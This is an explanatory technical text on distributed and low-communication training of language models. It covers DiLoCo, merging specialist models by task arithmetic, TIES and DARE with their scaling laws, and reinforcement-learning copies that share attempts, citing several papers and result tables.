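Data-parallel copies must exchange a full set of gradients after every step, which is slow when they are in different data centres. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which lets copies exchange updates far less often. Each copy trains on its own data for H steps, and the copies then average their weight changes, as in Hinton's rounds. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared weights with momentum, so each update also includes part of the updates from earlier rounds.

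*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo with data-parallel training, using up to eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. All runs for a given model size used the same total number of tokens, so when there were eight copies, each received an eighth of the data. The table gives the loss on text the models had not trained on; lower is better.

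| Weights in the model | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With one copy there is nobody to exchange with, so its advantage over data-parallel training must come from the outer optimizer. The fair measure of what dividing the data costs is therefore the comparison with one DiLoCo copy. Charles and colleagues summarise the losses up to 2.4 billion weights with the formula

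L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where N is the number of weights and M the number of copies. Doubling the number of copies raises the loss by 0.8%, and going from one copy to eight raises it by 2.4%, about as much as making the model 22% smaller.

The formula treats this penalty as the same for all models, but it fell from 3.3% at 90 million weights to 1.5% at 2.4 billion. It may not keep falling as models grow. Four copies did 0.26% worse than data-parallel training at 2.4 billion weights and 0.29% worse at 10 billion, although the researchers predicted the largest model's settings from those of smaller models instead of tuning them.

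The developer gets a faster run in return for a slightly higher loss. The best total batch size grows roughly as M^0.34, where M is the number of copies, so eight copies work best with about twice the batch of one copy. They take about half as many steps, and each copy handles about a quarter as much data per step as the single copy would.

Exchanging updates less often harms the model only slightly and requires much less bandwidth. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. From five steps upwards, the loss rose as the interval grew, but it rose less for larger models. In their simulation of a 10-billion-weight model, data-parallel copies needed a connection of 105 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing, while copies that exchanged updates every 100 steps needed 1.4 gigabits per second.

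Exchanging after every step gave the worst loss, possibly because of the outer optimizer's momentum rather than the frequency itself. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) removed the momentum and averaged the copies' weights after every step. With AdamW, the variant of Adam that Charles and colleagues used within each copy, this gave a lower loss than DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps, at every number of copies tested.

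### Larger groups and the choice of optimizer

Belilovsky and colleagues also extended the DiLoCo tests to 96 copies. They trained models with 512 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, with a fixed total batch of two million tokens and an exchange every 30 steps. With AdamW, eight copies had a loss 1.7% higher than data-parallel training did, the same gap that Charles and colleagues found at 550 million weights. With 96 copies, the gap was 12%. The loss rose by 9.9% from eight copies to 96, whereas the formula fitted to small groups predicts a rise of 2.9%. The fixed batch may explain part of the difference, because it left each of the 96 copies only about 20,000 tokens per step. Charles and colleagues instead chose the best batch size for each number of copies.

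The copies lose something even if they exchange updates after every step. Researchers have usually blamed such losses on drift, in which copies that train separately move towards different solutions, but copies that exchange this often have no time to drift. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so averaging the copies' weight changes is not the same as averaging their gradients first. Similarly, the average of the square roots of 1 and 9 is 2, while the square root of their average is about 2.24. The two ways of sharing that Hinton describes, averaging weights and averaging gradients, therefore give different results with optimizers like AdamW.

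In a 178-million-weight model trained with AdamW on 64 copies, the loss was 9.6% higher than with data-parallel training when the copies averaged their weights after every step, and 11.4% higher when they used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Most of the increase thus seems to come from the small, noisy batches that each copy's optimizer uses, and more frequent exchanges would do little to reduce it.

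Switching the optimizer to SPlus helps much more. SPlus rotates each gradient into directions along which its components are roughly uncorrelated, then keeps only the sign of each component. This makes the noise about equally strong in every direction, so no single direction dominates the error that remains after averaging. With 96 copies, SPlus reached a loss of 2.663, only 2.1% above its loss in data-parallel training, where the copies share their gradients at every step. It was also close to AdamW's data-parallel loss of 2.646. A related optimizer, SOAP, had a lower loss than SPlus up to 32 copies because its data-parallel loss was lower to begin with, but its loss rose more as copies were added.

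## Merging separately trained specialists

Copies that exchange updates every few hundred steps stay fairly close to one another. A developer can also train each copy separately to the end, as a specialist in a domain such as algebra or biology. The specialists' weights are then merged once into a single model that should have all their skills. The usual merging methods work without further training or the specialists' data. The marginal value of one more specialist is what it adds to the merged model, which can be positive or negative depending on which skills the developer tests.

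### Four ways to combine weight updates

A specialist's weight update is its weights minus those of the base model it started from. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector. Adding one task vector to the base recreates the specialist, and adding several gives a model with several skills.

Suppose three specialists have changed the same weight by +0.30, +0.20 and −0.10. Simple averaging takes the mean of the specialists' weights, so this weight changes by +0.13. Task arithmetic adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by a number λ that the developer chooses, so with λ at 0.5 the weight changes by +0.20. Averaging is the same as task arithmetic with λ set to one divided by the number of specialists.

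The TIES method is meant to keep updates from cancelling out. It first sets the smallest changes in each update to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to a positive or a negative number, and averages only the changes with that sign. If all three changes in the example survive the trimming, their total is positive, so the weight changes by the average of the two positive ones, +0.25.

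DARE deletes a random share of the entries in each update and enlarges the rest so that each entry keeps its value on average. If it deletes 20%, for example, it divides the others by 0.8. The developer then combines the resulting updates by task arithmetic or TIES.

### Why the specialists need a common base

These sums are reliable only for specialists that share a base, because the order of units within a neural network layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections moves the weights to new positions but doesn't change the network's outputs. Two networks that start from different random weights will probably develop similar units in different places, so averaging the networks' weights mixes unrelated functions.

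In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) describe earlier experiments in which researchers could average two networks without losing accuracy if the networks had shared part of their training, but accuracy could collapse if they had shared none. Some methods match the units of one network to those of another before merging. Specialists trained from the same base model usually don't need this step, because further training leaves most units in roughly the same roles.

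### How the loss falls as specialists are added

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the number of specialists on more than 10,000 merged models. Their base models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. From each base they trained nine specialists, in algebra, analysis, geometry, discrete mathematics, number theory, physics, chemistry, biology and code. For each number *k* from one to nine, they merged every possible set of *k* specialists, or a sample of the sets for the larger models, and measured the loss on held-out text from all nine domains. They did this with each of the four methods. The average loss closely fits

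L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches as *k* grows, A sets the size of the gap above it, and b is a small offset.

When b is zero, the second specialist lowers the loss by A/2, the third by A/6, and the *k*-th by A/(k(k − 1)). Going from one specialist to nine lowers the loss by 8A/9. The second specialist provides 56% of that reduction, and merging five provides 90%. The measured gains came slightly later. The median curve passed 85% at five specialists and 90% at six, which is about what the formula gives when b is one half.

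For the 32-billion-weight model and simple averaging, the loss fell from 0.493 with one specialist to 0.430 with nine. If b is zero, the second specialist accounts for about 0.035 of that drop and the ninth for 0.001, although both take the same amount of training. Using a larger base model lowers the loss more than adding specialists does. With nine specialists, the loss was 0.309 lower at 32 billion weights than at 0.5 billion, while going from one specialist to nine on the smallest base lowered it by only 0.077.

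The number of specialists worth training also depends on the domain. According to the fitted formula, bringing the loss in code within 0.01 of its floor takes eight specialists on the smallest base model and five on the 32-billion-weight one. In biology, it takes about 18 on either, twice as many as Wang and colleagues had. A developer can estimate the curve early, because the formula closely predicted the losses for merges of up to nine specialists when fitted only to merges of one, two and four.

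Returns fell more slowly in a larger test. Wang and colleagues merged up to 16 specialists on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, adding domains such as Japanese, Korean, medicine and emotion. The average loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.705 with six and 0.644 with 16. Going from two specialists to six thus brought 54% of the gain between two and 16, whereas the formula with b at zero predicts 76%. Setting b to about five fits these figures better, so the formula's general shape holds. But a developer who assumed that the first six specialists always bring nearly all the gain would have stopped too early. For code alone, the loss was lowest with 12 specialists, at 0.485, and rose to 0.491 with all 16.

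### Where the formula comes from

Let W be the base model's weights and Δᵢ the update from specialist *i*. A merge of *k* specialists with equal weights has the weights

W + (c/k)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)

where c is the overall scale, which is 1 for simple averaging. Let μ be the mean of all the updates a developer might draw, and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much they differ. The merged weights then equal W + cμ + e, where e is the error from having drawn only *k* specialists. It is zero on average, and its covariance is c²Σ/k, for the same reason that the average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/n.

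Near the point W + cμ, the loss is approximately

L(W + cμ) + aᵀe + ½eᵀHe

where a is the slope of the loss at that point and H its matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over all possible draws of specialists removes the middle term, because e is zero on average. The last term becomes half the trace of H times the covariance of e. The expected loss is therefore

L(W + cμ) + c² tr(HΣ)/(2k)

The first part is the floor, which depends only on the average update. The second part, A/k, grows with the differences between specialists. The same quantity, tr(HΣ), determines how much noise raises the loss in McCandlish's formula for batch size, although Σ there describes gradients from single examples. Merging specialists and enlarging a batch have similar diminishing returns because both average away random differences.

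The specialists in the experiments came from a fixed pool of nine, so the variance of the average reaches zero when all nine are merged. The expected loss is still a constant plus a multiple of 1/k. That constant is the floor, which is lower than the loss from merging all nine and is an extrapolation to more specialists of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues prove this only when the specialists are weighted equally, and unequal weighting could change the 1/k. The proof also leaves out the trimming in TIES and the deletions in DARE, which change the updates before they are averaged, though the same curve fits the measured losses for both methods. At 32 billion parameters, the choice of method mattered little, and losses were within about 2% of one another once eight specialists were merged. Wang and colleagues' version of task arithmetic is simple averaging with the combined update scaled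 down by a fifth.

### What happens to one specialist's skill

In an equal merge, each specialist's update enters at a weight of c/k. Suppose every update consists of a part S that all the specialists have in common and a part Uᵢ that only one of them has. The merged update is then

cS + (c/k)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₖ)

so the common part keeps its full strength however many specialists take part, while each individual part shrinks as 1/k. Nine specialists that have all learned to set out a solution step by step will pass this on intact, but the merged model receives only a ninth of what one of them learned about cell biology.

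A specialist's skill may shrink more slowly than its update. If the loss in the specialist's own domain is quadratic along its update and lowest at the specialist itself, applying 1/k of the update achieves 1 − (1 − 1/k)² of the improvement. That is 75% in a merge of two, 36% in a merge of five and 21% in a merge of nine. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds every update in full, but it also adds the part the updates share *k* times, so the model overshoots.

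Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, tested this on image classifiers, where they could control what the specialists had in common. They trained copies of one network on pictures with a small corner patch that gave away the correct label. One copy learned to read the label from the patch's colour and another from a pattern of grey noise, each with more than 98.5% accuracy. As the researchers moved the weights from one copy towards the other, the ability to read either kind of patch dropped sharply. When both copies had learned the colour patch, that ability survived, as did the general ability to classify pictures without a patch.

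*Fuse to Forget* (2023) reports the same pattern and a use for it. A shortcut is an accidental regularity that a model should not rely on, such as a patch that gives away the label. Merging models with different shortcuts removed the shortcuts and kept the skill that the models shared, and it did so better than training one model on the combined data. Averaging thus dilutes whatever only one specialist has learned, whether that is a shortcut or rare knowledge.

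### Merged models and their own specialists

The dilution doesn't show in Wang and colleagues' average loss because even a "merge" of one specialist is tested in all nine domains. On the algebra test, eight of the nine single specialists were trained on something else. Adding specialists makes it more likely that the relevant one is included, even as each one's share shrinks.

The two effects can be seen separately in scores they published for merges of up to five specialists. The specialists were based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and combined by task arithmetic. One was far better than the rest at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table groups the merges by whether they include that specialist and gives the average percentage of problems solved.

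| Specialists merged | All merges | Merges with the mathematics specialist | Merges without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 84 | 25 |
| 2 | 55 | 79 | 39 |
| 3 | 62 | 73 | 45 |
| 4 | 65 | 69 | 47 |
| 5 | 68 | 68 | none possible |

The first column of scores shows diminishing returns. The second column applies to a developer who already has the mathematics specialist, and in it every addition makes the model worse at mathematics. Scores in the last column also rise, perhaps because training on other subjects had damaged each specialist's arithmetic differently and averaging removed some of the damage.

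This explains an apparent conflict between Wang and colleagues, who found that more specialists lower the loss, and Yadav and colleagues, who found that they can ruin a merge. Yadav and colleagues tested each merged model on the tasks its specialists had trained for, then divided its score by the relevant specialist's to measure how much of the specialists' skill it kept. With Google's PaLM-2 at 8 billion weights, the ratio fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. By this measure, an additional specialist dilutes the others' skills and adds no new coverage.

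When the base model had already learned to follow a wide range of instructions, the fall was much smaller, from 0.91 to 0.86. Such a model can do much of each task before anyone specialises it, so less of its ability can be lost in a merge. Larger models also lost less. A developer who plans to merge many specialists should therefore probably improve the base model first.

How much the merged Llama model kept varied greatly between skills.

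| Test | Average single specialist | Best specialist | Merge of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37 | 84 | 68 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 25 | 55 | 25 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 30 | 54 | 42 |
| MBPP+ (simpler programming) | 48 | 56 | 57 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 48 | 82 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 49 | 54 | 53 |
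| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 48 | 50 | 51 |

On MMLU and HellaSwag, where the specialists had similar scores, the merged model matched or nearly matched the best of them. It did much worse on skills that only one specialist had. It was only average among the specialists at following precise instructions, and it refused fewer harmful requests than the average specialist did.

The alternative to merging, at the same training cost, is to keep the specialists separate. On these eight tests, the five specialists would average 60% if a dispatcher always sent each request to the best one for it. The merge averages 46%, and a specialist picked at random averages 38%. The merge costs less to run than the five specialists, because a developer has to keep only one model in memory.

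### Comparison with joint training

Instead of merging, a developer could train a single copy on all the domains together. Wang and colleagues report that merging approaches the quality of joint training with negligible computation, but they show the comparison only as a chart of normalised losses. The merging step does take little computation, as averaging nine specialists with 72 billion weights took one processor 38 minutes. But the specialists must be trained first, and training nine copies on one dataset each takes about as much computation as training one copy on all nine datasets, if each dataset is used once. Merging saves a lot of computation when the specialists already exist, or when a developer wants to add or remove one without training everything again.

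Yadav and colleagues found that merged models usually performed worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks. On tasks that none of the models had been trained for, merges of more than six instruction-tuned specialists did better than a jointly trained model, provided the base model had at least 24 billion weights. They suggest that merging several specialists reduces noise in the weights. This fits the derivation above, since averaging preserves what the specialists have in common, which is likely to be the part that transfers to new tasks.

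### Interference and specialists with nothing in common

Dilution weakens a skill even if the other specialists don't change the relevant weights. Interference occurs when they change those weights in another direction. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding one specialist at a time to merges of the 32-billion-weight model and recording how the loss changed in every domain. A science specialist lowered the loss in the sciences by 0.073 on average, and a mathematics specialist lowered the loss in mathematics by 0.012. The effect between the two groups was slightly harmful, as a mathematics specialist raised the loss in the sciences by 0.013 and a science specialist raised the loss in mathematics by 0.005.

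Five of the nine domains were branches of mathematics and three were sciences, so most of the specialists were trained on closely related subjects. All of them also learned from solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers measured the loss on held-out text from the same collections. Part of what the specialists had in common may therefore be DeepSeek-R1's writing style, which a merge would preserve and which would lower the measured loss. Specialists trained by different people for unrelated purposes would have less in common.

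In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected 12 publicly available descendants of each, and merged between two and 12 at a time. On 16 standard tests, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base and on every individual model, and the average gain was generally less than 1%. Three newer methods, designed to find separate directions in the weights for separate tasks, typically brought no notable improvement. TIES stayed close to the base model, but Hitit and colleagues had scaled its combined update down to a tenth, which allowed little change.

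Task performance can level off while the loss is still falling. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average score across all benchmarks rose from 41.1% with one specialist to 44.3% with two and 46.9% with five. On the 3-billion-weight version, the average rose from 37.5% to 38.6% with the second specialist, then gained only 0.2 points from the next three. Wang and colleagues do not claim that benchmark scores follow the formula.

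### Changing the curve

A developer who plans to merge specialists may get a better merged model by stopping each specialist's training before it reaches its own peak. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, divide a merged model's error into two parts. The first is how far the model is from the best fit to the training data, which shrinks as the specialists train for longer. The second is how much worse the model does on new data than on the training data. The theoretical upper limit on this second part grows with the number of training steps and with the square of the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Merged models should therefore get better and then worse as their specialists train for longer, and they did in tests on image classifiers.

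For language models, the best stopping point seems to depend on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) varied how long specialists trained, using small language models with adapters. It recommends training a specialist past the point where it performs best on its own if the developer will merge with a method that discards part of each update, as TIES and DARE do. A possible reason, based on Li and colleagues' theory, is that discarding entries reduces the part of the error that comes from differences between the tasks.

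*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) attributes diminishing returns to saturation, meaning that each new specialist has fewer directions in the weights that earlier ones have not used. It derives a point at which a developer should stop adding specialists. It also proposes giving the distribution of the merged weights heavier tails, and reports sustained improvement from doing so. The analysis covers only specialists trained with LoRA adapters.

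The specialists' updates also don't have to be weighted equally. LoraHub, for example, searches for the best weight for each adapter by trying combinations on sample problems, so a mathematics specialist could count for more when the problems are mathematical. A router keeps the updates separate and chooses which of them to apply to each request, so no skill has to be reduced to a fifth of its strength. In the Llama scores, a perfect router could recover roughly the gap between 46% and 60%, but a real one would make mistakes. Distilling the specialists into one model would also avoid averaging their weights, but it would require more data and training. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues tested these approaches. Both used methods that need only the models' weights, so their curves show the returns to the least demanding form of merging.

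## Reinforcement learners that share their attempts

Developers merge specialists after their training has ended. Copies can also exchange rollouts while they train, with each copy keeping its own weights and learning from the others' attempts. The receiver doesn't have to generate or check those attempts itself. These two steps often account for most of the cost of reinforcement learning, according to *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

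### Learning from one's own attempts and from another's

Many of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

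where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ the average reward for that problem and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

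The method assumes that a model trains on its own attempts, so an approach it takes often also appears often in its training data. Attempts received from another model instead reflect how often that model takes each approach. The usual correction is to weight each received attempt by the probability that the learner would have written it, divided by the probability that the sender would have.

The learner can weight each received attempt by a factor equal to its own probability of producing that attempt divided by the sender's. This gives an update that is right on average but noisy. Suppose the learner solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, while the sender does the reverse. Each algebra attempt from the sender then has a factor of 9, and each trial-and-error attempt has a factor of one ninth. Only one in ten received attempts uses algebra, but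 those attempts determine nearly the whole update. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the variance of the update that grows with the average squared factor. That average is 1 for identical models and 8.1 here, so by this measure the learner needs about eight received attempts to replace one of its own.

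Long attempts make the problem worse, because the factor for a whole attempt is the product of the factors for its tokens. If the learner's probability is 1% higher than the sender's at each of 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 21,000. Developers therefore clip the factors, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. This stops a few attempts from dominating the update, but the update is no longer right on average.

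### Eight copies with a common pool

Gensyn, which builds software for training models across decentralised networks of computers, tested sharing among copies that started out identical. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, SAPO (Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization). The team used GRPO to train eight copies of a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 billion weights for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzle, such as simplifying fractions and converting numbers between bases. In each round, a copy trained on eight items, each a problem with eight attempts at it.

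The researchers varied how many of the eight items came from other copies. Every copy put all of its items into a shared pool. When a copy took items from the others, it discarded any whose attempts all had zero advantage, then picked at random from the rest. The table gives the total reward that the eight copies collected over the run.

| Own items per copy | Received items per copy | Total reward | Change from the row above | New problems the group tried each round |
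|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | +293 | 48 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | +239 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | −147 | 16 |

Copies that received two items collected 52% more than copies that shared nothing. Going from two items to four raised the total by 28%, but going from four to six lowered it by 13%. Copies that received six items still collected 68% more than copies that shared nothing.

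Amico and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Copies that are doing well may get worse when they train heavily on the answers of those doing badly. The pool may also deteriorate when every copy takes a lot from it and contributes little. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each additional item a copy received also meant it contributed one fewer. When copies received six items each, the group tried only 16 new problems a round to fill 64 training places, so an average of four copies had to train on each problem.

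Total reward depends on steadiness as well as skill. Copies with six received items reached peaks about as high as copies with four, but their rewards swung widely as they learned things and then forgot them. SAPO may contribute to these swings because it treats a received attempt as if the copy had written it, without correcting for how unlikely that was, and the copies become less alike as they train.

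### How much the filter explains

The copies that shared could discard uninformative items from the pool, but the copies that did not share had to train on whatever they generated. This difference could account for much of the gain. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time. All eight attempts at a problem then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so a copy working alone learns something from an average of only 2.7 of its eight items. If it replaces two of its own items with informative ones from the pool, the average rises to 4.0, and if it replaces four, to 5.3. Replacing six adds little, because the other copies' 14 problems yield only 4.7 informative items on average, which gives the copy at most 5.4 in all.

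By this count, receiving four items doubles the useful training material and receiving six instead adds almost nothing more, which is similar to the measured totals. But the similarity depends on the assumed success rate, and at a success rate of 10%, four received items would increase the useful material by only 38%. A better baseline would let each copy discard its own uninformative items and train more than once on the others.

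The comparison also put the sharing copies at a disadvantage, because it matched the number of training items but not the compute used. A copy that received four items from others generated only half as many attempts as one working alone, yet collected nearly twice the reward. If generating attempts uses most of the compute, sharing would have had a larger advantage with equal compute.

Some of what the copies learned from each other may have been simple. The researchers first gave a separate reward for writing answers in the format the checking program expected, then dropped it because the copies picked up the format from each other almost immediately. Larger models often know such conventions already, so results for models with half a billion weights may overstate how much larger models would gain. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in showing that decentralised training works.

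An open trial on Gensyn's network gave more mixed results. Thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers, and a central judge regularly sent each model a random problem. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion weights performed significantly better in the network than alone. The stronger Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, did about equally well in the network and alone. The models chose at random from the attempts they received, without a filter, so filtering cannot explain the gain for Qwen2.5. Amico and colleagues suspect that better selection would have helped Qwen3 too, but they did not test this.

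### When sender and receiver differ

Even when sender and receiver hold the same weights, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and train with another, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in how the two programs round numbers and order calculations. *Jackpot* (2026) reports that the gap between different models is often ten times the gap in asynchronous training, where a model learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. When the researchers trained one model on another's attempts without aligning the two models' probabilities, training collapsed.

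Zhang and colleagues measured how much mismatch hurts performance when two models share all their attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B and its Instruct version, which have the same design but different weights, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models in the table that trained alone used GSPO, a method related to GRPO that applies one correction factor to each whole attempt. The scores are average percentages on seven mathematics tests.

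| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 78.9 |
| Alone | 68.4 | 79.9 |
| Alone, with twice as many attempts | 69.1 | 79.9 |
| Sharing, without special corrections | 58.3 | 69.1 |
| Sharing, with corrections | 75.5 | 81.8 |

Without special corrections, sharing attempts left both models worse than before training. The corrected method, HACPO, adjusts the average reward for the difference in ability between the models. It also gives more weight to the stronger model's attempts and less to attempts the learner would have been unlikely to write. With these changes, a partner's attempts helped the learner more than the same number of extra attempts of its own.

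The size of the benefit is less certain. Qwen3-4B had a much stronger partner, so part of its gain is what any weak model would get from a good teacher. Its partner scored only 1.9 points higher than when trained alone with twice as many attempts. Qwen3-4B trained alone with ordinary GRPO reached 71.7%, which reduces the advantage of sharing from 6.4 points to 3.8.

### Sharing attempts, value estimates or outcomes

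Models can avoid some of the mismatch by sharing less. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of sharing between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general-purpose one. Each model made five attempts at every problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems.

In the first arrangement, each model added all of its partner's attempts to its own training data, with clipped correction factors. In the second, the models shared only value estimates. Each trained on its own attempts but compared their rewards partly with the average reward of both models. If a learner gets one of five attempts right and its partner gets four of five right, the combined average is 0.5. The learner's wrong attempts are 0.5 below that average but only 0.2 below its own, so training against the combined average alone discourages them more strongly. But if all five of the learner's attempts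 fail, the partner's rewards give it no information about what a correct solution looks like.

The third arrangement, outcome sharing, supplies that solution. When all of a learner's attempts at a problem fail and its partner has solved it, the learner does its normal GRPO update and also trains to reproduce one of the partner's correct attempts. On every other problem, it learns only from its own attempts.

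Outcome sharing worked best. With it, GRPO improved the two models' accuracy on MATH by 17.9% and 25.3%, compared with 16.9% and 21.5% for GRPO alone. Sharing value estimates kept both models at or above the GRPO baseline through most of training. Sharing all attempts helped the stronger model for part of the run but held back the weaker one, and average accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller of outcome sharing's two gains over GRPO alone could be due to chance.

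The sharing methods differed much more in the extra tokens they required than in their results. Sharing all attempts meant that the models had to process each batch's 3.2 million tokens again to calculate the correction factors. Outcome sharing added 21,168 tokens, or 0.65% of the batch, and sharing value estimates added none.

Correction factors made the sharing of attempts workable but not good. Without them, the mathematics model finished at 58% instead of 69%, and the other model fell from a peak of about 54% to 46%. Even with the correction factors, clipping affected 11% of responses shared between these two Qwen models and 70% of those shared between a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which divides text into tokens differently.

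Correct attempts can also harm a learner that doesn't need them. In a further test, each model trained alone with GRPO and then trained on all of its partner's successes. Their final scores were 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than after GRPO. The second stage included problems the learner could already solve, and it had no GRPO updates to keep the learner close to its own way of reasoning. The test does not show which of these caused the drop.

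### How often a partner can help

On 500 MATH problems, each of the two Qwen models solved about 65%, and their correct answers together covered 74%. Each model solved about a quarter of the problems the other had failed, compared with the roughly 65% expected if their failures had been independent. The two models agreed completely on the easiest third of the problems and differed mainly on the hardest third.

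During training, one model less often succeeds where the other fails, because each has five attempts of its own. In one batch of 256 problems, outcome sharing applied to nine problems for one model and seven for the other. Both models failed on another 61, where sharing between them could not help.

More partners would bring further rescues, with diminishing returns. If every model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt and makes K independent attempts, it fails all of them with probability *f* = (1 − p)ᴷ. As with the peers who each knew a random share of 100 skills, the probability that the *k*-th partner is the first to supply what the learner lacks is

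fᵏ(1 − f)

With five attempts each, this gives the following probabilities.

| Success rate per attempt | First partner | Second partner | Third partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 24.2% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

Partners help most on problems of middling difficulty, but their value declines most slowly on hard problems as more partners are added. Their value also changes during training, as hard problems become easy and the learner no longer needs help with them. If the partner is an identical copy, its five attempts have the same chance of success as five more by the learner, so the benefit of sharing is that the learner doesn't have to make those attempts itself. Different models can gain more from sharing if one has a fair chance of solving problems the other almost never solves.

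That may be why outcome sharing between a Llama and a Ministral model beat GRPO alone by 10 to 30 points on several tests of common sense and science. But the checker marked correct answers wrong if they were not in the required format, and some models in this wider set of tests started with low scores under that rule. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from learning the format, as it may have in SAPO.

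### From Tan's hunters to selective sharing

Long before language models existed, researchers asked whether learners should share experience. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had hunters on a grid learn by trial and error to catch prey that moved at random. He compared cooperating hunters with the same number of independent ones, whereas most earlier work had studied single agents.

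When one hunter caught the prey, it could send the other a record of the whole chase, which the receiver replayed to update its policy, the rule it used to choose moves. In other tests the hunters shared a single policy or periodically averaged their policies, much as Hinton's copies average their weights. All these methods made learning faster, and records of an expert hunter's chases helped most. But independent hunters eventually performed just as well, because each could learn everything it needed on its own. SAPO ran for 2,000 rounds and Liu and colleagues' main comparison made 15 passes through the data, which is too short to establish whether sharing raises a language model's final level or only gets it there sooner.

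Tan's hunters could use one another's records without correction factors because they used Q-learning. A hunter keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *x*. After receiving reward *r* and arriving in situation *y*, it makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β(r + γV(y) − Q(x, a))

where V(y) is the highest estimate for any action in *y*, β sets the speed of learning and γ reduces the value of later rewards. How likely the hunter was to choose the action appears nowhere in the formula, so another hunter's move is as valid a lesson as its own. GRPO instead changes the probabilities of whole attempts directly, which is why the sender's probabilities matter.

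Sharing could still fail without such a mismatch. Tan also let hunters tell each other where they saw prey. This slowed training when the hunters could see only a short distance, because one often lost sight of the prey before the other arrived. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) used neural networks instead of tables of estimates, and found that two agents that exchanged randomly chosen experiences did no better than a single agent. Choosing which experiences to send cut the number of attempts needed to master the task by 51%. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023) also found that agents did better when they shared a few highly relevant experiences than when they shared all of them.

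How relevant an experience is also depends on which agent receives it. In *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*, Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) studied networks of up to 729 agents that carried out tasks or passed them to neighbours. Supervising agents grouped agents with similar workloads and let them share experiences within each group. With nine supervisors, sharing improved performance by about 30% in a network of 100 agents and by 40% in one of 729. A sevenfold increase in possible partners therefore added only ten percentage points. When the researchers added enough noise to make the grouping meaningless, sharing was as likely to double the agents' cumulative shortfall during learning as to halve it.

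## Agents that copy one another's written skills

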